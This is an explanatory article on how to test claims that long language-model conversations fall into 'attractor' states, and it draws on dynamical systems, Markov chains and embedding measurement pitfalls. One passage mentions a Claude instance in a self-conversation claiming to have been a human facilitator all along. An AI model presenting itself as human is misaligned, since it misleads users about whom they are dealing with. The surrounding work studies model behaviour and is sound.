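# Testing claims of attractor dynamics in long language-model conversations

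## What it means to call a conversation an attractor

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a changing system approaches from a range of starting points, stays near, and returns to after a small push. Researchers who study large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have borrowed the word for patterns that appear late in long conversations. It became popular in 2025 with the "spiritual bliss attractor state", a slide into gratitude and near-silence between two copies of Claude, which Bowman and Fish discuss in *Claude Finds God*. Seeing a pattern often is not enough to call it an attractor, because the word also implies that conversations with different starting points will reach the pattern and that they will return to it after a small disturbance.

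Most uses of "attractor" concern persona drift, self-conversation or agent loops. Persona drift is a change during a conversation in the character or instructions a model follows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that plays a beginner so that designers can test software on it, but starts to respond like an expert as the session goes on.

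In self-conversation, two instances of the same model write to each other without a human. In the 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two instances of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 start by discussing rock climbing and end up sending each other the same message over and over: "Grades are local." / "Different gym, different scale."

An agent is a model with access to tools, such as a search function, that works through a task in many steps. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server but didn't mark the one it found as visited, so it ran the same search three times and got the same coordinates each time.

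### How a conversation feeds on itself

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the reply is complete. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Assistant Axis* that training on next-token prediction enables a model to play many characters, and later training teaches it to play one in particular, the helpful Assistant. They use "persona drift" to mean slipping out of that trained character. In the example of the simulated beginner, the model instead slips out of a character that a researcher assigned.

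In an ordinary chat, the model stays the same from turn to turn, but the transcript changes. At each turn, the software gives the model the text so far, called the context, and adds the model's reply to it, so each reply becomes part of the next input. A process with this property is a conversation loop. In self-conversation, each of two model instances receives the other's reply as if a user had typed it. For agents, *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the cycle as reasoning, calling tools, observing the results and updating the state, repeated until the agent finishes the task or reaches a step limit.

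This kind of feedback makes the mathematics of dynamical systems relevant. A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The state must include everything that affects what comes next, which for a pendulum means its angle and speed. The sequence of states is called the trajectory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the standard definition, in which the rule is deterministic, so a given state always has the same future. A conversation loop differs because the model samples tokens at random, so the loop's state, mainly the text in context, determines only the probabilities of what comes next.

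Researchers rarely compare whole transcripts directly. Instead, they compute an observable from the state, such as a score that another model assigns to the latest reply, or a text embedding, which is a vector that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. The difference matters because an observable can stay constant while the state changes, as in the climbing conversation, where the latest message stops changing but the transcript keeps growing.

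### Bowls, pendulums and chaos

A ball released anywhere inside a bowl will come to rest at the bottom because of friction. The bottom is a fixed point, a state that the rule maps to itself, and it is also an attractor. Its basin is the set of starting states whose trajectories end there, which for a ball released from rest is the inside of the bowl. Not every fixed point is an attractor. The top of an overturned bowl is a fixed point, since a perfectly balanced ball stays there, but it is not an attractor, because the slightest touch sends the ball away for good.

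Repetition alone does not show that a system has an attractor either. A clock's pendulum loses energy to friction and regains it from a spring or weight, and these balance at one particular width of swing. If someone widens or narrows the swing by hand, it returns to that width. An attracting cycle like this is called a limit cycle. An ideal pendulum with no friction or drive also repeats its motion, but a push permanently changes its swing. Recordings of the two pendulums swinging undisturbed would look alike, so distinguishing them requires a push.

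In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a text version of the limit cycle, which appeared when models paraphrased their own paraphrases. In one example, the seventh version calls the US Senate filibuster a "safeguard" against a majority "dominating" the minority. The eighth uses "protection" and "overpowering" instead, and the ninth returns to "safeguard" and "dominating". The seventh and ninth versions differ by a single word, so the cycle is approximate.

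A chaotic attractor holds trajectories within a limited region but never lets them repeat, and inside that region neighbouring trajectories separate at an exponential rate on average. A pendulum with friction can move this way if a motor drives it back and forth at a suitable strength. The arithmetic is easier to follow in the logistic map, a standard example that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into the next one:

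x(t+1) = a · x(t) · (1 − x(t))

With a = 2.5, almost every starting value leads to the fixed point 0.6. With a = 3.2, the values eventually settle into a two-step cycle between about 0.51 and 0.80. With a = 3.9, they wander without settling, but they stay between 0.095 and 0.975 once they enter that range. With this same a, starting values of 0.400 and 0.401 lead to 0.60 and 0.37 after fourteen steps.

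Chaos needs both stretching, which moves neighbouring values apart, and folding, which keeps them in a limited region. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of stretching without folding, a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Neighbouring values separate exponentially, but they go to infinity and never return near where they began, so the rule is not chaotic. In conversations, the random sampling of tokens will also separate two runs from an identical start, whatever the dynamics.

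Mathematicians have not agreed on one definition of "attractor". In *On the Concept of Attractor*, Milnor (1985) compared the definitions in use and found that most required some form of stability. His own does not. It requires only that a randomly chosen starting point have a positive chance of ending up at the set, and that every part of the set be needed for this. In one of his examples, a point moves around a circle in steps that shrink to zero at a single spot. The point approaches that spot from behind wherever it starts, but a small push past the spot sends it all the way around again. The spot is an attractor under Milnor's definition but not under most of the others he reviewed. There is good reason to keep the stability requirement for conversations, because people who call a model "stuck" usually mean that a small correction will not free it.

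### Five claims of rising strength

Published uses of "attractor" mix at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence. Below, a "run" means one conversation from its opening to its last turn.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar endings | Runs end in similar places | Many independent runs whose final turns lie closer together than those of a comparison group |
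| Convergence | Runs from different starts come closer together | Deliberately different openings, with distances between runs at early and late turns |
| Persistence | The end region lasts | Runs that continue long after arrival, with a count of departures |
| Return | Disturbed runs come back to the region | Inserted disturbances, with undisturbed runs from the same point for comparison |
| Low dimension or chaos | A few variables govern the motion, or nearby trajectories separate exponentially within bounds | A dimension estimate or separation rate that suitably matched random series do not reproduce |

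The claim that conversations end similarly is about frequency, so a single striking transcript cannot support it. In the comments under *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a reader raised this concern about a conversation in which an instance of Claude Opus 4.5 claimed to have been a human facilitator all along. The reader suspected a temporary slip, and the post's author replied that it had happened only once.

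Two conversations can converge on the same attractor without matching turn by turn. If they fall into the same two-message cycle one turn apart, they differ at every turn. On a chaotic attractor, runs approach the same region but move apart from each other inside it. A test of convergence should therefore compare the whole sets of late turns that different openings produce.

Whether a state appears persistent depends on the length of the experiment. A random process can stay in a metastable state, a region it eventually leaves, for much longer than the thirty turns of a typical experiment. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) distinguishes lasting moves from temporary ones, since a run may jump to a new region when an experimenter inserts text and later return. Kaplanski also compares undisturbed runs with one another, because sampling alone sends some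 of them to different regions. The rate at which this happens is the stochastic floor, and a disturbance counts as having an effect only if it moves runs at a higher rate.

Convergence, persistence and return together make up the ordinary meaning of an attractor. If all three hold, runs that share a basin and last long enough will end similarly. A claim of low dimension or chaos describes the motion, and it neither implies the other claims nor follows from them. For example, a ball at rest in a bowl is on an attractor but isn't chaotic, and some frictionless systems are chaotic but have no attractor. The claim of low dimension or chaos is at the top of the scale because it takes so much data to support.

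Careful authors often say which sense they mean. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, call the regions where a model's debates with itself end "attractor-like basins", by analogy with dynamical systems. Their use of the term covers similar endings and, in part, convergence and persistence. Kaplanski describes his regimes as measurements in the space of text embeddings and says he has not proved that classical attractors exist inside the model. Others tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the findings.

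### Patterns that only look like attractors

A trend can be mistaken for convergence to an attractor. Suppose replies get a little shorter at every turn because the topic is running out. If the experimenter stops every run at turn thirty, all of them end in short replies, and a plot of the endings shows a tight cluster. The cluster's location depends on when the experimenter stopped, and in longer runs the replies would keep shrinking, perhaps down to nothing.

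Conversations can end alike because the model has a fixed style. If it writes the same way whatever came before, it will begin and end every run in that style. Bricknell's *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026) faces a similar problem. Bricknell gave DeepSeek V3 a thousand existing conversations, asked after each one which part of it felt "most alive", and tentatively called the five clusters in the answers attractors. One commenter replied that the question itself might be creating the clusters and suggested asking a very different one. More fundamentally, the experiment collected one answer per conversation and fed none of the answers back to the model, so it contains no trajectory that could approach an attractor.

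A model's house style is a difficult case because it passes the obvious tests for an attractor. Runs from any opening end up in it, and the first reply after a disturbance returns to it. A rule that sends every state to the same place does formally have an attractor, but a trivial one in which earlier turns have no effect. A no-feedback control tests for this by having the model generate each turn from the opening prompt alone, without the accumulated conversation. If the pattern is just as strong in the control, feeding the conversation back to the model did not produce it.

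A measure with a limited range can make a system that is still changing look settled. Leins and colleagues rate simulated students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder on eighteen items, each from 0 to 3, so the total lies between 0 and 54. A persona that has lost every visible symptom will keep scoring 0, however much else about it changes. The limit is harder to spot in *SPASM* (2026), a system for simulating conversations between personas. It puts the same questions to a persona at intervals and measures drift as the cosine distance between the text embeddings of the current and original answers. Cosine distance cannot exceed 2, and two answers to the same question will rarely come close to that. Once the answer has little in common with the original, the curve flattens, and it would stay flat even if the persona continued to change greatly.

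The last process that can be mistaken for an attractor is a random walk that has not yet gone far. If each turn moves the conversation one step in a random direction, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of turns, reaching about 5.5 step lengths after 30 turns and 55 after 3,000. Over a short experiment, the conversation seems to stay in one region, and runs from a shared opening stay fairly close together, although nothing holds them there. A spread between runs that keeps growing as the runs get longer is a sign of a random walk.

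### Why the word matters

Calling a pattern an attractor means predicting how new conversations will go. If they start within the pattern's basin of attraction, differences between their openings should stop mattering after enough turns, and the effects of a small disturbance should fade. A regularity in past transcripts does not by itself support either prediction.

Suppose the simulated beginner has begun to respond like an expert, and the researcher inserts a single reminder of the role. If the expert voice is an attractor and the reminder is too weak to push the run out of its basin, the effect wears off and the expert voice returns. A lasting correction would require changing the loop or repeating the reminder. If the persona is instead drifting steadily towards the expert voice, the drift resumes from wherever the reminder left it, so the reminder delays the change by some turns. If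 the persona is on a random walk, it continues from its corrected position with no pull towards the expert voice. Counting how many earlier sessions ended in the expert voice can't distinguish between these cases.

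## State, memory and randomness in a conversation loop

The same model with the same opening can behave quite differently over fifty turns, depending on how much of the conversation the surrounding software keeps. Kaplanski therefore splits a loop into a generator and an update rule. The generator is the model with its instructions and sampling settings, and it draws an output Y at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state X. The update rule, which a programmer chooses, builds the next state from the two:

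X(t+1) = U(X(t), Y(t))

An attractor is a property of the generator and the update rule together. A finding such as "this model falls into ritual thanks" is therefore incomplete until the researcher reports what the software kept between turns.

### Four update rules

Under a replace rule, the software replaces the old state with the latest output, so X(t+1) = Y(t). For example, a program might have a model rewrite a sentence, then rewrite the result. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (Tacheny, 2025) treats the prompt and the sampling settings as part of the rule that turns one text into the next. With the same model, a prompt to paraphrase led to a stable cluster of texts, but a prompt to negate did not.

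If the program alternates between two prompts, the latest text is no longer a complete state, because what follows a given sentence also depends on whether the step is odd or even. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* by adding the active prompt to the state.

Under an append rule, the software adds each output to the end of the text so far, and the state is the whole transcript. A dialogue rule also labels each message with its speaker. The labels are part of the state because a model can respond differently to the same sentence depending on whether it is labeled as the user's or the model's own. In self-conversation, the two instances see opposite labels, so the full state includes both versions of the transcript, any separate instructions and whose turn it is.

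A clipped rule is an append or dialogue rule with limited memory. In Kaplanski's standard set-up, the software keeps the last 12,000 characters and deletes the rest. Two conversations with different openings but the same last 12,000 characters then have identical probabilities for everything that follows. The opening affects what follows only through its influence on the remaining text. Other programs keep the instructions permanently and compress older turns into a summary, so their state consists of the instructions, the summary and the recent turns.

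Suppose a text starts as "Hello" and the model happens to produce "Hi" every time:

| Update rule | State after one output | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Hi | Hi | Hi |
| Append | Hello Hi | Hello Hi Hi | Hello Hi Hi Hi |
| Clipped to two words | Hello Hi | Hi Hi | Hi Hi |

The replace state repeats immediately, and the clipped state repeats as soon as "Hello" has dropped out. The append state and the state of an unclipped dialogue never repeat, because they get longer at every step. These loops therefore have no fixed points or cycles in their full state, so any recurrence must be in an observable, such as the latest message.

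This limits what we can conclude from a repeated message. When a replace loop produces the same text twice, the probabilities of all later outputs are the same both times. In the climbing conversation, each further copy of the message changes the input, which may make the model more or less likely to break the pattern. The transcript's length is also limited. The GPT-4o-mini model in Kaplanski's experiments accepts at most 128,000 tokens, and a program that reaches such a limit has to stop, or cut or summarise the transcript. If it continues, the update rule is different, and a pattern from the first thirty turns may not continue.

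### A finite number of states

A Markov chain is a random process in which the present state alone fixes the probabilities of the next one. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, show that a language model generating text is a Markov chain with finitely many states. Their argument needs a finite vocabulary, a context window of bounded length, and a model and sampling settings that stay fixed. With V possible tokens and room for K of them, the number of possible contexts is

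V + V² + … + V^K

A model with two symbols and a context window of three positions has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each sequence of one to three symbols. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the number of possible one-token transitions is roughly a 1 followed by 9,632 zeros. Each new token lengthens the context until the window is full, and then each new token replaces the oldest one. A chat with truncated memory is also a finite chain, and each turn consists of many token steps.

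If the program uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, the loop is deterministic apart from small variations that the hardware can introduce. A deterministic loop with finitely many states must eventually revisit a state and then repeat everything that followed the first visit, so it always ends in a cycle (a fixed point is a cycle of length one). Saying that such a loop "has an attractor" in this sense adds nothing to saying that it is deterministic and finite.

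The same thing happens when a computer simulates chaos. In *When More Data Become Less Informative*, Velichko and Pham (2026) used 32-bit arithmetic to run the logistic map with a = 4, where the exact equation is chaotic. For each of the 10,000 starting values they tried, the computed sequence had exactly repeated an earlier number by step 7,612, and it could only cycle after that.

How soon the cycle begins is more informative than whether one occurs. If a rule sent each state to a randomly chosen one, the first repeat would typically come after roughly as many steps as the square root of the number of states. For GPT-3's contexts, that number of steps is a 1 followed by about 4,800 zeros. A greedy loop that repeats within ten steps, as paraphrasing loops often do, therefore has far more structure than a finite number of states alone would produce.

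A finite system also cannot be chaotic in the strict sense, since a chaotic trajectory never repeats. Waelbroeck and Zertuche, in *Discrete Chaos*, describe views ranging from refusing to call any finite system even approximately chaotic to accepting one whose cycles grow exponentially longer as the system gets bigger. They define chaos for an idealised system with infinitely many states and ask whether the finite one approaches it. The distinction can be unimportant over short times. According to *Network analysis of chaotic dynamics in fixed-precision digital domain* (2018), Binder and Jensen found in 1986 that counterparts of the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, still work for a finite-precision logistic map. A claim of chaos in a conversation can therefore be only about how trajectories separate over a limited time, or about an idealised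 version of the loop.

### When every state stays reachable

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so if the program samples from the full distribution, any full window of text can eventually follow any other. Zekri and colleagues prove that the chain then has exactly one stationary distribution (the long-run share of time spent in each state) and that it approaches this distribution from every opening. Any region that looks like an attractor is therefore metastable, meaning that a run will eventually leave it, unless the region covers practically everything the loop ever does.

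The proof gives little idea of how long "eventually" is. It bounds the remaining influence of the opening after n tokens by

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps. Suppose every token always had a probability of at least one in a million, which is generous. For a window of 2,000 tokens, the only guarantee would be that ε is at least 1 divided by a 1 with 12,000 zeros, and the bound would be useless for any run that anyone could carry out.

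Temperature, the setting that controls how evenly sampling spreads over likely and unlikely tokens, strongly affects how quickly a model's chain reaches its long-run distribution. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model on a string of zeros and ones and computed its 14-state chain. The chain took about 30 steps at temperature 2 and about 300 at temperature 1. At 0.2, it had not reached that distribution after a million steps.

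Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, found long-lived traps in a different kind of loop. At each step, they blanked out one randomly chosen token in a text and had BERT, a model that fills in blanks, replace it. Every text remained reachable, but runs of 10,000 steps stayed in some configurations for hundreds or thousands of steps. One trap consisted of 100-token texts with at least 90 exclamation marks. In all 200 texts they sampled from its edge, the expected number of exclamation marks rose at the next step.

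They also prove a limit on how fast a run can escape. If every replacement that leads out of a region scores at least Δ below the current token, the chance of leaving in one step is at most

V · e^(−Δ/τ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and τ the temperature. With 30,000 tokens and Δ = 20, this is about one in 16,000 at temperature 1 and one in 8 trillion at temperature 0.5. The same region can thus be a brief stop at one setting and practically permanent at another.

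Metastability requires more than a long stay in one place, because a process that does everything slowly will also stay there. *Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that compares two time scales. Its model of step-by-step reasoning has clusters of closely connected states, joined by rare transitions whose probability is of order ε. A set of representative states, one from each cluster, forms a metastable system if, as ε shrinks, moving from one representative to another becomes negligibly rare compared with reaching one of them from elsewhere. If a cluster has M states and only a few have exits, a run spends about 1/M of its time at an exit and takes it with probability about ε, so it stays for about M/ε steps. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is about 10,000 steps, while movement inside the cluster may take only a few.

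Even when a loop handles only single sentences, a long experiment can end before the loop reaches its long-run behavior. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 450 sentences in chains of 500 successive steps, and about two thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences in the last fifty steps. The researchers also estimated transition probabilities from the first half of each chain and calculated the long-run distribution they implied. This distribution predicted the second half less well than the frequencies from the first half did.

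### Regions with no exit

Many programs sample from only part of the distribution. Top-p sampling, a common setting, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and sets the probabilities of the rest to zero. This can make a region that is hard to leave impossible to leave.

Suppose two copies of a model keep exchanging the same ten-token message, and each token has a probability of 0.95. Under full sampling, the exact message recurs with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, only the 0.95 token can be chosen at each position, so the message is certain to recur as long as those probabilities stay above 0.9. If the transcript isn't clipped, they may drop as the copies accumulate, and the model could then sample other tokens. If the software clips at message boundaries and the window contains only copies, the state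 itself repeats, so the probabilities don't change and the loop continues.

A loop like this may have several closed regions, as Geng and colleagues point out about their own loops. The opening can then affect which region a run stays in forever, and runs from the same opening may end in different regions by chance. Each starting state has a certain probability of ending in each region, so a basin is no longer a set of starting states with one destination each.

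### A chain with three states

Imagine a self-conversation that is always in one of three states: ordinary talk (A), philosophy (B) or ritual thanks (C). The probabilities for the next turn are as follows:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary talk | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B, philosophy | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| C, ritual thanks | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Let h(A) and h(B) be the average number of turns to reach C from A and from B. A run leaves A with probability 0.2 per turn, so it spends 5 turns there on average and then goes to B. It leaves B with probability 0.25, after 4 turns on average, and one departure in five goes back to A. Therefore

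h(A) = 5 + h(B)

h(B) = 4 + 0.2 · h(A)

which gives h(A) = 11.25 and h(B) = 6.25. Once in C, a run stays for 1/0.01 = 100 turns on average. It then drops back to B and needs 6.25 turns to return, so its long-run share of time in C is 100/106.25, or about 94%.

In an experiment of 30 turns starting from A, about 97% of runs reach ritual thanks, but only 17% ever leave it. With five runs, there is a 39% chance that the researcher sees no departure at all and concludes that the state is permanent. The arrivals cannot correct this impression, because they do not depend on the probability of leaving C:

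| Chance of leaving C per turn | Average stay | Runs that reach C within 30 turns | Runs that leave C within 30 turns | Long-run share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 turns | 97% | 81% | 62% |
| 0.01 | 100 turns | 97% | 17% | 94% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 turns | 97% | 2% | 99.4% |
| 0 | forever | 97% | 0% | 100% |

Only turns spent in C provide evidence about the chance of leaving it. If the true chance is 0.01 per turn, there is a 5% probability of seeing 300 such turns without a departure, so that result would be fair evidence that the chance is lower. The turns could come from one long run or from twenty runs of fifteen turns each, provided the chance of leaving stays the same throughout a visit. In a real conversation it may not, because the label "ritual thanks" covers many different transcripts. The state could become harder to leave as thanks accumulate, and then estimates of the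 chance of leaving based on short visits would be too high for long ones. Comparing departure rates early and late in a visit is a simple check.

### Attractors that move with the noise

Crauel and Flandoli (1994), in *Attractors for random dynamical systems*, define attractors for random systems another way. Persistent noise of a standard kind eventually pushes a system out of every fixed bounded region, so their random attractor is a set that moves with time and depends on the particular sequence of random shocks. It attracts runs that start in different places but receive the same shocks.

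Runs that receive the same random shocks can behave very differently from runs with independent shocks. For example, two balls in separate hollows of a valley stay apart without noise. Flandoli, Gess and Scheutzow (2014), in *Synchronization by noise*, prove that if both balls receive identical shocks, they end up moving together, and the random attractor shrinks to a single moving point. Balls with independent shocks do not merge this way.

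The equivalent for conversations would be to run two different openings with the same random numbers. Sana and colleagues did something similar with their fill-in-the-blank models. They linked the random choices of two runs so that the choices agreed as often as possible. Runs from unrelated passages merged quickly at high temperatures but did not merge within 10,000 steps at low ones. The boundary was at a temperature of roughly 1.5 to 2. Conversation experiments usually draw fresh random numbers for every run, so they can reveal shared regions but not a random attractor.

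### Closed loops and live users

All of this assumes a closed loop, in which the state fixes the probabilities of everything that comes next. A conversation with a live user is a driven system, meaning that it receives input from outside the loop. For example, the user may change the subject because of a phone call, and nothing in the transcript determines how likely that was. The model then responds to each input but has no trajectory of its own that could approach an attractor.

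To close the loop, a researcher has to specify a user policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next user message in every state. The simplest policy is to send "continue" every time. In Kaplanski's dialogue experiments, the model plays both a curious user and a helpful agent. A fixed list of questions also works, but the position in the list becomes part of the state. For an agent that edits files, the state also includes those files, and a live website is an outside influence.

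In one version of their experiment, Velichko and Pham paused the logistic map after every hundredth step and shifted its value to a neighbouring number that the computer could represent. A repeated value then no longer proved that the sequence had entered a cycle, because the next shift could send it elsewhere. Likewise, a repeated reply in a chat with a person doesn't prove a cycle, because the person's next message can change the conversation's course.

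The partner's policy can matter as much as the model. Suppose the partner in the three-state chain is a simulated user who responds to ritual thanks (C) by returning to ordinary talk (A) with probability 0.2, and that the chain otherwise stays in C. Visits to C then last 5 turns on average and returning to C takes 11.25, so the long-run share of ritual thanks falls from 94% to 31% without any change to the model.

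## Turning a conversation into a measured trajectory

Turns in real transcripts don't come with labels as they did in the three-state chain, so a researcher has to choose an observable, compute it at every turn and treat the results as the trajectory. If the measurement involves no randomness, two conversations with different values are in different states. Conversations that share a value can still continue in different ways, because every observable discards most of the state.

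### What each observable discards

| Observable | What it keeps | Two different states that can look identical |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding of the latest reply | Roughly its topic, meaning and style | The same farewell after ten turns and after a hundred |
| Internal activations | The model's intermediate numbers at chosen layers and tokens | States that differ only at layers or tokens the researcher did not record |
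| Next-token distribution | The probability of each possible next token | Two transcripts after which the reply will probably start with "I" but then go in different directions |
| Judge score | The strength of one trait, such as agreement | A warm agreement and a curt one |
| Average questionnaire answer | The model's overall position on fixed questions | Neutral answers throughout, and an even mix of the two extremes |
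| Compression ratio | How repetitive the text is | An endlessly repeated joke and an endlessly repeated apology |

An embedding can be computed from the text alone, so it works for any model. Recording activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, requires access to the model itself. Researchers often reduce these activations to a few directions. For example, the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues places a reply on a single line, so a change at right angles to that line doesn't affect the reply's measured position.

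The next-token distribution seems closest to the state, but it covers only the first token of the next reply, while the state determines the probabilities of whole replies. Using it also requires recording probabilities during the run. Kaplanski suggests measuring an inserted disturbance by its improbability under the model instead of by its length, but did not record the probabilities needed to do this.

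Different measurements of the same conversation can support opposite conclusions. In debates between models, Ko and Geiping computed embeddings, had another model score eight traits such as flattery, and asked the debaters after every turn to rate their support for the proposition from 1 to 5. Grok 4.1's replies as supporter and as opponent became similar in embedding space, but its stated positions in the two roles remained different. A study that used only embeddings might have reported that the two sides were converging.

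*Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found a similar reversal when it compared how far human and model writing moves over time. The human's writing moved further in about 68 to 80% of matched pairs when measured by sentence embeddings or by scores for thought and emotion, but in only 22 to 26% when measured by word frequencies. Models apparently changed their wording more than humans did and their meaning less, so a claim that a text "drifts" should specify the observable.

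Judges and questionnaires can also introduce patterns of their own. In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) used a model to label manipulative replies in 202 conversations between four people and several chatbots. The judge saw its previous five annotations with each new batch of turns. As Schessl notes, a label may therefore persist because the behaviour persisted or because the judge had seen its earlier labels. Having the judge score replies separately and in random order avoids this, although some traits are hard to recognise without context. Researchers should give questionnaires in a copy of the conversation, because otherwise the questions and answers become part of the transcript and may change its course.

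### Averages that settle by themselves

An obvious way to represent the state is to embed the whole transcript at every turn. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), a study of how long models stay consistent under attack, derives some of its measures of drift this way. But each new turn makes up a smaller share of the transcript, so the embedding moves less and less regardless of what is said.

Suppose the transcript's embedding is the plain average of its turn vectors, and these are independent random draws with variance s² (their mean squared distance from a common centre). If M(t) is the average after t turns and v(t+1) is the next turn's vector, the average moves by

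M(t+1) − M(t) = (v(t+1) − M(t)) / (t+1)

The new vector has variance s² and the old average has variance s²/t. The mean squared step is therefore (s² + s²/t)/(t+1)², which simplifies to s²/(t(t+1)), and the root-mean-square step is

s / √(t(t+1))

Two runs with the same centre also approach each other, because averaging removes the random differences between them:

| Turn t | Next step of the average | Distance between two runs' averages | Next step between single replies |
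|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71s | 1.41s | 1.41s |
| 5 | 0.18s | 0.63s | 1.41s |
| 10 | 0.095s | 0.45s | 1.41s |
| 29 | 0.034s | 0.26s | 1.41s |

No turn in this example depends on any earlier turn, and the individual replies keep varying as much as ever. On a plot, though, the runs would slow down and merge, as they would when approaching a fixed point.

Real encoders don't average turns exactly, but some procedures come close. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) embeds each sentence of a multi-sentence text separately and takes a weighted average. An encoder's input limit can have an even stronger effect. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares models' reasoning across languages, uses an encoder that accepts only 128 tokens. This does no harm there because the encoder receives one sentence at a time. But if the input were a growing transcript and the software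 cut off the excess at the end, the embedding would stop changing once the transcript passed 128 tokens.

The remedy is to embed each reply separately, as Ko and Geiping do for debates and Tacheny does for repeated rewriting. The same precaution applies to compression ratios. A standard compressor usually does better on longer texts because it can refer back to more earlier material, so the ratio for a whole transcript can fall even if the replies don't become more repetitive.

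### Windows that overlap

A compromise is to embed the last few turns together. A window of three turns shares two of them with the next window. If the turns are independent and the observable is their average, neighbouring windows have a correlation of 2/3, which falls to 1/3 for windows two turns apart and to zero for windows three turns apart. The average also moves only a third as far per turn as the single replies do, so the trajectory looks smooth.

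Kaplanski computes embeddings for the latest output, for the last three outputs and for the last 4,000 characters of context, which hold six or seven outputs. By the same arithmetic, neighbouring values of the longest window would correlate at about 0.85 even if the outputs were independent. The choice of window also changes the results. In the loop with limited memory, Kaplanski counted how often a 400-token insertion moved a run to a new cluster that it was still in at the end. The rate was about 16% with the longest window and 27% with the final output alone.

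Schessl's conversations show the same pattern in real data. The correlation between neighbouring turns averaged 0.91 for cumulative measures and 0.71 for rolling windows, but only 0.17 for measures based on the distance between successive embeddings. Overlap would produce this order, but the measures also track different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of overlap.

Windows cause a separate problem at the start of a conversation, where their growth from one turn to full length can itself produce a trend. One of Schessl's correlations was −0.127 across all available turns but 0.008 once the window had filled.

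Taking differences between turns removes slow trends but can create an apparent oscillation. If the values are independent, an unusually high one produces a rise followed by a fall, so successive changes have a correlation of −1/2. Similarly, steps between the embeddings of independent replies tend to partly reverse the previous step, at an average angle of about 120 degrees in a high-dimensional space. A zigzag is therefore not enough to show a two-step cycle. In a true two-step cycle, replies two turns apart are more similar than adjacent ones, whereas independent replies are equally dissimilar at every separation.

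Overlapping windows also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because a hundred correlated turns contain less information than a hundred independent ones. Schessl tested 113 pairings of a measure with a label, and 65 appeared significant when every turn counted as a separate observation. Of these, 35 remained significant under a stricter procedure that also resampled whole conversations. Some of the other 30 may be real associations that the stricter test was too weak to detect. For claims about attractors, it is safest to use single replies or windows that do not overlap, and to treat each run as one observation.

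### Smooth curves from random walks

An embedding may have hundreds of dimensions, so researchers often plot it in two. The usual method is principal component analysis. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that captures the most remaining variation.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what this method does to a random walk. If the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, and the walk is long, component k explains this share of the variance:

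6 / (π²k²)

The first component of the random walk explains 61% of the variance and the second explains 15%. A two-dimensional plot therefore captures about three quarters of the variance, even though the walk has no preferred direction. The exact values for a walk of thirty points are nearly the same. High explained variance in a plot of one run is therefore not evidence that a few variables govern the run.

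The shape of the plot is just as misleading. For a walk of n steps, the position on component k at step t follows cos(πkt/n), up to a scale factor. The first component is half a cosine wave, which is flat at both ends. In a thirty-turn walk, it covers about 26% of its range in the middle five turns and only 7% in the last five, so the run seems to leave one resting place and settle into another. The first two components plotted against each other form a smooth arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the result with a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the curves matched closely.

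A simple check is to continue the run to sixty turns and recompute the components. If the slowdown comes from the method, it will move from turn thirty to turn sixty.

The same problem occurs in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, discuss Shinn's finding that principal component analysis produces oscillating components from data that only vary smoothly or contain the same signal at shifted times. An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains the effect of time shifts. If every neuron has the same brief response at a slightly different time, a second component appears that resembles the response's rate of change. Conversations could produce such a component too, if every run makes the same transition but some make it a turn or two later than others.

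Projection can also exaggerate convergence between runs. Kaplanski computes components from many runs together, and for short outputs the first two typically hold only 10 to 15% of the variance. Points that overlap in a plot of those two components may be far apart in the other dimensions. Plots are still useful for finding patterns, but distances should be measured in the full space, where Ko and Geiping compute their main statistics.

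Full-space distances need careful interpretation as well. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a random walk with a pull towards a centre, the simplest noisy system with something like an attractor. In many dimensions, the walk doesn't settle at the centre. It wanders at a nearly fixed distance from it, equal to

1 / √(α(2 − α))

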